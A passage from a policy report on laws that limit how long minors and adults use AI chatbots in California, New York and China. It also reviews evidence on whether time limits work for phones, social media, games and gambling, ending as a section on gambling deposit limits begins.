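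Only a parent can change these settings, so they are defaults for the parent but hard limits for the teenager. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), parental controls must let the parent adjust each setting, and the settings stay as they are if no parent has linked an account.

Minors can still chat late into the night under these limits. Suppose a sixteen-year-old starts at 10 p.m. The session limit stops her at eleven, but the law doesn't define how long a break must last before a new session can begin, so she may be back a minute later. By midnight she has used up her two hours. If the provider's day ends at midnight, she then gets two more and can chat until 2 a.m. A provider could prevent this by resetting the count at 5 a.m., but SB 1119 requires neither that nor quiet hours. She could also get another two hours by switching to another company's chatbot.

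The student with forty quick questions would never reach the limits. Someone who depends on a companion character but talks to it only briefly each night would notice the loss of its memory far more than the time limit. The law makes no exception for urgent conversations. It separately requires a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, but it has no rule for what happens if the hour runs out during such a conversation.

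SB 1119 also regulates what the model writes. Providers must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging a child's breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to hide their use. They don't have to make the model advise anyone to stop.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a provider negligently failed to apply the daily limit to 10,000 children, it could owe $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm can sue too, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

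SB 1119 deletes the break reminder requirement that SB 243 introduced and sets no later date for the deletion. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old requirement would apparently lapse six months before the new limits begin. Providers may well keep their reminders during those months, but it seems they would not have to. The new law then requires "usage reminders" for children but does not specify how often.

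### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York's second law, S9051B, lists twelve "unsafe" features that providers may not offer to minors, including flattery, claims to be human, sexually explicit material and encouragement to keep the chats secret. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the twelve bans limits length of use. The closest one, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A chatbot could keep a child talking for five hours without breaking this ban. Some of the other bans might shorten use indirectly, since a child has fewer reasons to return to a chatbot that can't flatter them or recall their earlier troubles. This is a guess, though, and the law sets no target for length of use.

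The bans could also make it riskier for a provider to let its model tell a child to stop chatting. Under S9051B, a chatbot may not volunteer content about a minor's emotions beyond a direct reply, offer personal opinions, or use information about the minor's well-being from an earlier session. A model that wrote "You were exhausted yesterday, so maybe go to bed now" might break the last rule, while a pop-up saying that the user has been chatting for an hour would not. A cautious provider may therefore prefer to leave such advice to the interface.

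It is unclear how a court would read these rules. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Jim Steyer of the watchdog group Common Sense Media, however, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

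S9051B covers general chatbots as well as companions, except those that can respond only on topics within a narrow purpose such as customer service. Providers can offer the listed features to adults only after checking their age, and a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The three-hour notice from the 2025 law remains in force alongside the new bans.

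### China's rules on human-like services

In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would have required providers to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, SiliconANGLE reported. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of China's AI governance beyond its earlier focus on controlling content, to cover addiction and other psychological harms.

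The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The draft covered services that engage in "emotional interaction", whereas the final rules cover those that provide it on an ongoing basis. Since regulators changed the draft, the final rules may not include the two-hour reminder, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal.

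China's final rules address overuse in some form. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists anti-addiction measures separately from extra protection for minors and elderly people, which suggests that the anti-addiction measures apply to adults in general. Providers must also detect emotional distress and intervene in crises, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Work assistants are exempt, as are services for education and scientific research, so someone who can't stop asking a work assistant for help may get no protection.

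The rules bar providers from offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and require a guardian's consent before providers offer other human-like services to children under 14. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a Huanqiu commentary on the rules, says the existing youth modes in such apps are often a formality, because teenagers can easily bypass them and the apps don't require identity checks.

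### Which laws limit adults, and what parents can decide

| Law | Whom it protects | What the provider must do about length of use | Who can change the limit | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law (since November 2025) | All users of AI companions | Give notice at least every three hours that the companion is not human | Nobody | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | Users the provider knows are minors | Show a break reminder at least every three hours, by default | The text doesn't specify | Injured people, by suing |
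| California SB 1119 (limits from July 2027) | Under-18s, and everyone if the provider doesn't check ages | Stop chat after one hour in a session and two hours in a day | A parent | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Under-18s | Nothing specific | Not applicable | Attorney general |
| China's measures (since July 2026) | Users of services for ongoing emotional interaction | Curb addictive use (the draft proposed a break reminder after two hours) | Guardians consent to use by under-14s | Government regulators |

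In the United States, then, the only one of these duties aimed at adults' long sessions is New York's notice, which an adult can simply ignore. (The European Union's AI Act also requires chatbot providers to disclose that users are dealing with a machine, but disclosure is not a limit on time.)

SB 1119 could restrict adults in another way. A provider must either determine users' ages, normally from information that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or apply the children's protections to everybody. If Ruth's provider applied them to everybody, it would have to limit her to two hours a day until it had actual knowledge that she was an adult. Most providers would probably rather check ages than cut off paying adults, but a small company might not.

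For teenagers, much depends on what happens when a parent does nothing. A busy or uninterested parent who never schedules ChatGPT's quiet hours leaves the teenager with no blocked hours. Under SB 1119, the same parent leaves the teenager with a two-hour cap. The law thus protects children whose parents aren't paying attention, at the price of holding some sensible seventeen-year-olds to a limit that their parents would have lifted if they had got round to linking an account. (A minor whom a court has declared independent seems to be worse off still. The law does not count that minor's mother or father as a parent for this purpose, so apparently nobody can change the settings.)

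To reduce that problem, SB 1119 requires providers to actively promote parental controls and, from 2028, to test whether parents and children can find and use them. Providers must also let parents block access completely for children under 16.

### Can a "not human" reminder do harm?

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that repeatedly reminding isolated users that a companion chatbot is not human may distress them. Someone who talks to a companion every evening usually already knows that it is a program, and the reminder may come just when they have found some relief from being alone.

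One reply is that New York requires few of these notices. Someone who chats for fifteen minutes a night would see one a day, and someone who chats for seven hours straight would see three. Another is that some users do lose track of what they are talking to. A reminder might help them, though one sentence every three hours seems a weak remedy for a delusion.

An experiment could show who is right. Outside New York, a provider could randomly give some lonely users the "not human" notice and others a message that mentions only how long they have been chatting, then compare the two groups' distress and how soon they stop chatting.

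Even without that experiment, the warning is a good reason to separate reminders to take a break from reminders that the companion is an AI. A message about the time can interrupt a long session without mentioning the companion. SB 243 puts both reminders in one notice, so a teenager who might have accepted a suggestion to rest also has to read that the companion isn't real. SB 1119 has separate requirements for usage reminders and AI notices, and it lets providers choose the timing and wording of each. New York's companion law requires only the reminder that the companion is an AI, which is the one that worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

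### Do time limits restrict speech?

Time limits face a legal objection in the United States because the First Amendment protects the freedom to speak and to receive what others say. Virginia has already tested this objection with a limit much like California's. Its law requires social media platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day unless a parent consents to more.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but on 27 February a federal judge blocked its enforcement while a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, went ahead. The judge found that NetChoice was likely to win on First Amendment grounds but did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

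NetChoice argues that the law curtails minors' ability "to engage in core First Amendment activities", according to MediaPost's *Tech Industry Battles Virginia Over Social Media Time Limits* (2026). A time limit applies to all kinds of speech, so a fifteen-year-old who has spent her hour on dance videos can't then read the news or answer a friend. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, replies that social media is "addictive and harmful to children", according to MediaPost's *Virginia Renews Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026).

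Virginia is losing so far. On 24 August a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court refused to let the state enforce the limit during its appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). At a hearing on 28 October one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested he would uphold the block, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. The block stays in place unless the court lifts it.

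Appeals courts elsewhere have been more receptive to restrictions that look heavier than an hour a day:

- A divided Sixth Circuit panel revived an Ohio law that bars children under 16 from opening social media accounts without a parent's consent (Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law* covers the ruling).
- The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's social media use, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*, and rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law on access for under-16s, as Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports.

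If a state may require a parent's consent before a child opens an account, it is hard to see why it couldn't also require consent for a second hour of use. The comparison isn't exact, because the laws cover different platforms and courts may apply different tests, but it makes the Virginia ruling a poor guide to how other courts will rule.

California's SB 1119 has the same basic design as Virginia's law, so it invites the same challenge. An opponent could add that it also restricts 16- and 17-year-olds, whom Virginia's law doesn't restrict. California could respond that SB 1119 allows twice as much time, and that a teenager who reaches the limit loses only a machine's replies and can still talk to everyone she knows, whereas a cap on social media cuts her off from other people's speech. That defence is limited, because she may also use the chatbot to learn about politics or her own health,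 and freedom of speech includes the freedom to look things up. California is in a different circuit from Virginia, so the Fourth Circuit's decision won't bind courts there. If a court did strike down the time limits, the rest of SB 1119 could survive, including the rule against discouraging breaks.

Reminders are easier to defend because the user can carry on talking. A provider could still object to having to display the state's message, but American courts are generally more tolerant of required notices that state plain facts. "You are not talking to a human" states a fact, so it is probably safer in court than advice to "take a break", even though it may distress lonely users.

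## Do limits on phones, social media and games work?

Nobody seems to have measured how chatbot reminders and caps affect people's use, but researchers have tested similar limits on phones, social media and games. In trials, people who set their own limits usually cut down somewhat. Limits set by companies or governments have worked less well, though the evidence on those is also weaker.

### Daily limits that people chose and could snooze

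*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most detailed trial of self-set limits, run in the United States in 2020. The three economists recruited about 2,000 adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram and asked them to install Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which apps they used and for how long. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the trial focused on, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

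The economists assigned the trial's two treatments at random and independently of each other, so some people got both and some got neither.

In one treatment, people in a bonus group earned $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This was about $2.50 for every hour they stayed away. They used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than people without the bonus. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less for a while apparently makes it easier to keep using them less, which economists call habit formation.

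The other treatment gave people limits that they could set themselves. They chose a number of minutes a day for any app on their phone. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise one in the middle of an evening. Warnings appeared five minutes and one minute before the time ran out, and then the app closed. Most people could "snooze" the limit for extra time, but some had to wait first. The economists picked the wait at random for each person: none, two minutes, five minutes or twenty. A fifth of the group couldn't snooze at all. (Anyone could opt out of the limits for good, and about 4% did.)

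The economists suggested limits that matched the screen time each person had described as ideal, but didn't require or pay anyone to set one. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the apps 22 minutes a day (16%) less than people without access. In the last week of the trial, six weeks after the final survey, the difference was still 19 minutes a day.

The limits did reduce use, but by less than people had planned. Keeping to the limits they chose would have cut 53 minutes a day across all their apps, and they fell short mainly because they snoozed the limits. People with limits also spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps on the same phone and, by their own estimates, about 4 more minutes on social media and browsing on other devices. That leaves a net saving of about 6 minutes of screen time a day.

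Whether this matters depends on what the person wanted. Someone who regrets the time she spends on Facebook may be glad to spend it on a podcast app. Ruth wants to be asleep, so switching apps won't help her. But people in both treatment groups reported losing less sleep to their phones and scored lower on a smartphone addiction scale. Their general well-being barely changed. The bonus raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the limits raised it by 0.04, an increase that could easily be chance.

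The trial could also help settle how long a chatbot should make users wait, as with the earlier idea of a "Continue" button that works only after ten minutes. But the 22 minutes is an average over everyone with limits, from those who could snooze them immediately to those who couldn't snooze them at all. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a comparison of the different delays as forthcoming work.

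A short delay might work better than its length suggests. Someone who has to wait five minutes is deciding whether to scroll in five minutes, not whether to scroll now. If temptation fades quickly, her choice will be closer to the one she would have made before she was tempted. By contrast, people who come to regret a limit they can't override may abandon the tool altogether.

An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) had similar results. Participants used social media more than they had predicted or wanted, and soft commitment devices, which they could override, helped them use their phones less. Allcott and colleagues credit Hoong with pioneering the method of encouraging people to adopt self-control tools and then comparing their actual use with their predicted and ideal use.

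A soft commitment can also be a reward. Education Research Report's *Incentives Against Phone Use in the Classroom* (2025) summarises a field experiment at a large American public university, in which an app rewarded students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used the app were more focused, attended more and were more satisfied with their studies, but they also spent less time studying outside class. Any improvement in their grades was too small to distinguish from chance. They may have felt less need to study afterwards because they had concentrated more in lectures.

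### How much use comes from poor self-control?

Allcott and colleagues estimate that their participants would use social media and browsers 31% less if they had no self-control problems. This often-quoted figure is about twice the reduction that the limits achieved.

They began with the effect of the bonus, which made an hour of use cost $2.50 and lowered use by 56 minutes (0.93 hours) a day. At that rate, lowering daily use by a full hour would take a price of about $2.68 an hour (2.50 ÷ 0.93).

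Next, they asked what price would have had the same effect as the limits. In the first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours, a day:

0.405 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour

A tax of $1.09 an hour would reduce people's scrolling to the amount they would have chosen in advance. The researchers treat the size of that tax as the strength of temptation.

Finally, they allowed for habit. From the way the bonus effect faded, they worked out that using an app one minute a day less for three weeks leads to about 0.34 minutes less in the next three weeks, 0.10 less in the three after that, and so on. These later savings add up to about 0.49 minutes. If the person keeps the original saving going, each later saving produces further savings in turn, and a lasting cut of one minute eventually grows to

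1 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

Multiplying the 24.3 minutes by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

The last step is doubtful because, if weaker habits doubled the effect of the limits over time, that effect should have grown during the trial, but it shrank from 24 minutes to 19. The economists acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that the limits removed all of people's self-control problems, which seems unlikely for people who kept pressing snooze. It seems safest to say that poor self-control accounts for at least the 16% that the limits removed, and perhaps twice that.

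People also vary widely around this average. Using the same model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single cap for everyone would be pointless for the first group and probably too high for the second.

The model's estimate of the harm to the average person is small, about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. The average participant gave up a similar amount, $4.20, to keep the limits for another three weeks. Most people seem to get a lot out of social media even though they use it more than they would like.

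The trial recruited its participants in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, through an advert for a study of phone use. The effects were similar for participants under 30, but the trial had nobody under 18, the group that most of the new chatbot laws protect.

### A pause before the app opens

Phone Dashboard intervened after people had used up their time. An app called one sec intervenes earlier, when someone tries to open an app they have chosen to use less, such as Instagram. A pop-up makes them wait briefly, shows a message inviting them to reconsider, and offers to close the app.

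In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), Grüning and colleagues followed 280 people for six weeks as they used one sec, which shows a pop-up when users try to open apps they have selected. After seeing the pop-up, people closed the selected app 36% of the time. By the end, they also tried to open these apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two changes reduced openings by more than half.

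This figure isn't comparable to the 16% from Phone Dashboard, though it looks far better. Grüning and colleagues counted how often people opened apps, and someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay twice as long each time. Their field study also had no control group. People tend to install a tool like this when they are most annoyed with themselves, and some would have cut down anyway.

To find out which part of the pop-up was responsible, the team ran a separate online experiment in which 500 people could watch short social media videos. The option to back out had the largest effect. The delay also reduced how many videos people watched, but by less, and the message inviting them to reconsider made no difference.

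OpenAI's break prompt shows a message, which had no effect in that study, but lacks an option to stop, which had the largest effect. OpenAI could easily add a button marked "Close and pick this up tomorrow". Anthropic's quiet hours are closer to the tested design because they let people come back later, but they have no delay.

A pause may also become less effective as people get used to it. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) studied longer-term everyday use of one sec. Over time, users tried to open their target apps less often, but were more likely to continue past the pause when they did. The researchers interpret this as a sign of more intentional use, with idle attempts disappearing and deliberate ones remaining. That is plausible, but users would also continue more often if they had learned to sit through the pause without thinking.

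### Reminders during use

Reminders that people can dismiss are the closest match to what chatbot providers offer, and the results for them are mixed.

*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of Wellspent, an iPhone app. The 70 participants were mostly students and young professionals in Germany, with an average age of 26. Half of them set up Wellspent after a week of normal use. They named the apps they considered a problem, chose how many minutes of continuous use should trigger a reminder, and picked something else to do, such as reading. The reminder filled the screen until they dismissed it, then came back every few minutes while they stayed in the app.

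By the third week, the Wellspent group had reduced their daily use of their most problematic app by about 29 minutes compared with the control group. They also felt their smartphone use was less of a problem. But the trial's main measure, a scale of problematic social media use, showed no clear improvement.

A 29-minute reduction is surprisingly large for a reminder that people can dismiss, and the true effect may be smaller. Only 45 people supplied screen-time figures. The Wellspent group also started higher, at 77 minutes a day against 59 for the control group, and people with unusually high figures in one week tend to have lower ones later whatever they do. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the app.

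It also took many reminders. In the second week the group received 19,522, roughly 80 per person per day. People heeded about a third of them, which meant only that they stayed out of the app for at least a minute. One participant found the constant notifications annoying and changed the threshold whenever they wanted a longer session. By comparison, OpenAI shows its adult users an occasional pop-up at a time it chooses.

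Gentler reminders seem to wear off fast. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a 2025 trial, tested built-in iPhone features that are easy to opt out of and cause little friction. Participants' old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

There is less research on stronger tools. Of the 32 studies in *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a 2026 review, ten let people monitor their own use, six used nudges, five added friction and only four blocked or removed anything.

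### How many people use these tools, and for how long?

Only 5% of the people Allcott and colleagues screened for their trial said they already used an app to limit their phone use. But when the researchers offered some of them a way to set limits, 89% of that group set at least one tight enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the trial.

The gap between 5% and 89% should encourage anyone who designs such tools. Allcott and colleagues think it arose partly because phone makers and platforms bury their limits in settings menus, whereas the trial's surveys walked people through the choice. They expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without that help. The participants may also have been keener than most people to limit their screen time, since they had agreed to let researchers record it for months.

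In the Wellspent trial, 25 of the 32 people still in the intervention group kept using the app in the third week, when they were free to stop. But that is a short time, and they had received a year's premium subscription for taking part.

Figures from an app's ordinary users look worse. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues studied Detox, an iPhone app that can block other apps for a minute or so after a spell of continuous use. Of the 472 users who completed its daily check-in in November 2024, 252 (53%) had switched the reminder off or set the threshold so high that it never triggered. They still opened Detox every morning, but it no longer restrained their scrolling.

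The researchers showed 138 of these lapsed users a screen suggesting a one-minute break after every ten minutes of use, and 46% accepted. Those who accepted then interacted with the reminders much more, and their interaction stayed higher than before, while those who declined behaved much like the control group. A chatbot provider could easily do something similar. If Ruth turned on her quiet hours in July and then pressed "Continue" every night for a month, Claude could ask her one lunchtime whether she still wants them and whether a different hour would suit her better.

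### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In 2023 TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. The limit was soft, because a teenager who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching. Parents who linked their account to their teenager's could choose a different limit, from 40 minutes to two hours.

TikTok found in a test that the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. The average teenager in the test was already using the app for well over an hour a day, so the prompt had plenty of chances to work. The results became public through Kentucky's complaint against TikTok, one of several that American states filed in October 2024, which cites the company's internal documents (OPB, *States probed TikTok for years*, 2024).

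According to the documents, TikTok judged the tool by other measures, including "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the state also alleges TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. If that is true, TikTok would have reconsidered a prompt that worked as well as the limits in Phone Dashboard. The plaintiff selected these extracts, and TikTok has said that the complaint takes outdated documents out of context. The minute-and-a-half figure is harder to dismiss because it comes from the company's own experiment.

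Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require default limits that users can adjust or turn off. TikTok's experience casts some doubt on this popular proposal. Its limit applied to teenagers by default and still changed almost nothing, presumably because most of them hadn't wanted it and could get past it in seconds.

The European Commission has come to a similar view of TikTok's tools. In preliminary findings published on 6 February 2026, it said the app's addictive design breaches EU law. It considers the screen-time tools ineffective because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction", and doubts the parental controls because they demand time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, and to phase out features such as infinite scroll.

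Tamsut (2026), in *EU says TikTok's 'addictive design' harms children*, reports that TikTok strongly rejected the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The findings are provisional, but if the Commission confirms them, a provider could no longer assume that regulators will accept dismissible reminders alone as a serious safeguard.

### Government limits on gaming

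China has gone much further than prompts. From November 2019 it limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it tightened the rules, allowing them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Game companies have to check players' identities and shut out minors who have used up their time.

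*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2019 rule's effect using records from Unity, an American company whose software many games run on. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese gamer profiles, according to Shen of the South China Morning Post. They ran from August 2019 to January 2020, including some months before and after the change. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week (PocketGamer.biz).

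Zendle and colleagues found no reduction in heavy play. After the rule came in, an account was 1.14 times more likely to show heavy play in any given week. The estimate is very precise because there was so much data (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.139 to 1.141), but they had decided beforehand to ignore any change smaller than a doubling, so they don't regard it as a meaningful increase. The result held for the stricter rule of 2021.

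The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests for the common view that China's limits failed. Its records are anonymous and include adults, whom the rule didn't affect. If minors made up a tenth of heavy players and the rule stopped every one of them, heavy play overall would fall by only 10%, which a small rise among adults could hide. January also includes Chinese school holidays, when people have more time to play. And with 2.4 billion profiles in a country of 1.4 billion people, many players must have had more than one, so someone who played two games for three hours each might not count as a heavy player.

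The study does show that the rule had no dramatic effect on heavy gaming in this part of the industry. That still matters, because the government failed to transform the country's gaming habits as it had hoped.

Evidence specifically about minors suggests that the 2021 rule did sharply reduce their time online. But they didn't study measurably harder, get better grades or become healthier, and they reported slightly lower well-being. A strictly enforced limit can apparently change how children spend their time without producing any of the benefits adults intended. California's two-hour cap on companion chatbots could have the same result, because a teenager who loses an hour with a chatbot may spend it on videos instead.

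South Korea restricted when children could play instead of how long. From November 2011, its "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., mainly so that they would sleep. Choi, Cho and colleagues used national surveys to compare teenagers the ban covered with those it didn't (*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, 2018). They concluded that the ban's effect on internet use was too small to matter in practice, and advised policymakers to try something else.

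The ban was easy to get around. Children could log in with a parent's identity number, and the law didn't cover phone games, which were just becoming popular. It also didn't cover videos or messaging, so a fourteen-year-old whose game stopped at midnight could switch to those. South Korea abolished the ban from January 2022. It kept a separate scheme that lets parents or young players ask a game company to block play during hours they choose. OpenAI now offers parents a similar setting called quiet hours.

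### Why some limits changed behaviour and others didn't

| Limit | Who chose it | What carrying on took | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone Dashboard | The user | Pressing snooze, for most people after a wait; impossible for a fifth | 22 minutes a day less (16%), about half of which moved to other apps |
| one sec | The user | A short wait at each opening | Openings down by more than half, with no control group |
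| Wellspent | The user | Dismissing a message every few minutes | 29 minutes a day less on one app, in a small trial |
| TikTok's prompt for teenagers | TikTok | Entering a passcode | 1.5 minutes a day less (1.4%) |
| China's 2019 gaming limits | The state | An adult's account, or another pastime | No fall in heavy play among all ages |
| South Korea's night-time ban | The state | A parent's identity number, or a game on a phone | Too small to matter |

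The clearest difference in the table is who chose the limit. People who picked the app and the number of minutes themselves cut down, while people who were given a number mostly didn't. Wellspent and TikTok are the most useful comparison because both let the person carry on at once. Wellspent's users had already decided they were spending too long on Instagram, and the reminder helped them act on that. A reminder can't do the same for a fifteen-year-old who is happy with two hours of TikTok.

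This doesn't prove that choosing a limit makes it work. People who choose one already want to cut down, and they might respond to an imposed limit too. The comparison is also between adult volunteers and ordinary teenagers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give limits to people who all want one, but let only half of them choose it. Either way, a limit will probably work better if the provider first finds out which users want one.

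The evidence that friction helps is weaker than one might expect. Grüning and colleagues found that a delay alone reduced viewing, and the iPhone features with little friction soon lost their effect. But Wellspent's reminders worked well with hardly any friction, perhaps because there were so many of them. The Phone Dashboard trial's comparison of snooze delays should be more informative, since it assigned different delays to people who otherwise had the same tool.

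The effect of limits that people don't want depends on how easily they can get around them. A strict enough rule does restrict people, as China's second one apparently did. South Korea's ban was law but had little effect, because it covered only one kind of game on one kind of device. Even willing users of Phone Dashboard moved half the time they saved to apps they hadn't limited.

### Two ways in which chatbots differ

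People often open a social media app out of habit, and one sec works partly by making them pause when they do. They are more likely to open a chatbot because they have a question. A pop-up at ten o'clock wouldn't have stopped Ruth, who had an email to write and drifted from it only later. So a pause at the opening will probably help people like her less than it helps Instagram users, though it might suit the student who asks forty quick questions a day and no longer notices.

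A limit during the conversation would reach Ruth at the right time, but it can do more damage than closing a video feed, which loses the user almost nothing. If a chatbot closes while someone is halfway through an email, she loses the email, or at least her train of thought. However, a chatbot normally waits for its user to type, so each answer provides a stopping point that a feed with autoplay lacks. A reminder could appear after an answer without interrupting anything.

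People can also switch chatbots more easily than social networks. As Allcott and colleagues explain, the value of a social network depends on who else uses it. A teenager blocked from the app where all her friends are can't replace it by downloading a different one. Ruth can move to a second chatbot, so users would probably evade a limit at one provider even more than they evaded the limits in Phone Dashboard. The exception is someone attached to one companion character that remembers months of conversation, because no other service can supply that character.

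But a chatbot is also easier to give up because your friends aren't on it. Some people stay on social media longer than they want because everyone they know is there and they fear being left out. If Ruth logs off her chatbot at eleven, nobody will notice she's gone, and nothing will happen there overnight without her.

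## What does gambling research show about voluntary and mandatory limits?

Gambling is the best-studied comparison for limits on chatbot use. Online operators (the companies that run gambling sites) record each customer's every deposit and bet, so researchers can check what people did instead of asking them. Regulators have also made operators offer or impose almost every kind of limit proposed for chatbots.

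The evidence is less independent than ideal, because operators own the records and the industry pays for some of the research. The company whose site hosted the most important trial below also funded the lead author's doctorate, and an industry body paid for part of the Australian work. Both teams still reached some conclusions that were probably unwelcome to operators.

### The tools, and how many people use them

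Many researchers and companies speak of "responsible gambling tools", a name that others dispute because it seems to put the responsibility on the gambler. The main ones are:

- **Deposit limit:** a cap on the money a customer can pay into an account in a day, week or month. It doesn't stop them from betting money that is already there.
- **Loss limit:** a cap on stakes minus winnings.
- **Pop-up message:** a notice during play that gives information or suggests stopping, and that the customer can dismiss.
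- **Forced break:** a pause that the operator imposes after a long session.
- **Time-out:** closure of the account at the customer's request, for anything from a few hours to about a year.
- **Self-exclusion:** the same for longer, often for years. In Britain, one request to a service called GAMSTOP shuts a person out of every licensed online operator for at least six months.

A voluntary deposit limit is a commitment device, and some operators let customers lower it faster than they can raise it. At bet365, a large British operator, customers can lower a limit immediately but must wait 24 hours to raise one, and then confirm that they still want to. Someone who is losing at midnight therefore gets a night's sleep before the limit can go up. Claude's quiet hours have no delay, so Ruth can press "Continue" at once.

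Few gamblers use consumer protection tools unless prompted. Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury (2021), in *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use*, examined the accounts of 39,853 customers at six Australian betting sites over the year to June 2019. About 16% had a deposit limit at some point, under 2% took a short time-out, and fewer than 1% excluded themselves. People who took time-outs or excluded themselves bet more often and lost more than other customers, while those who used only deposit limits were similar to those who used no tools.

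The share of customers who set a limit and used nothing stronger ranged from 1.2% at one site to 36% at another, so the way a site offers limits may matter a great deal. A change in Australian law supports this. From May 2019, sites had to make every customer either set a deposit limit or decline one. Five of the six sites already had some such system. At the sixth, the number of people setting limits each month rose from 4 to 187, according to the University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021), though that was still only about a fifth of the 850 customers studied there.

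Many customers later changed their limits, most often by raising them. The amounts also suggest that some people set their limits without much thought. The median daily and weekly limits were both 100 Australian dollars, and the median monthly limit was 108, although 100 dollars a day allows about 3,000 a month. Heavy gamblers may prefer daily limits, which would explain some of this gap but probably not all of it.

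Uptake has not obviously improved since. Heirene and Wohl (2025) report in *Setting limits on expectations* that 8.5% of about 25,000 customers of two Australian sites had an active deposit limit in January 2024. They call this an apparent decline from 16%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older one includes anyone who had a limit at any time in a year.

Heirene and Wohl also ask how many customers we should expect to use these tools. Someone who bets twice a year on a big match may not need one, and nobody has worked out what share of customers does. Some people who would benefit avoid the tools because they think they are only for problem gamblers, and using one feels like admitting weakness. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* (2026) adds that sites often encourage this belief by listing limits under headings such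 as "help" or "gambling problems". A chatbot provider could avoid this by putting quiet hours beside the ordinary notification settings.

### More limits, but no smaller losses

The Australian law shows that operators can get people to set limits. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether people then lose less money.

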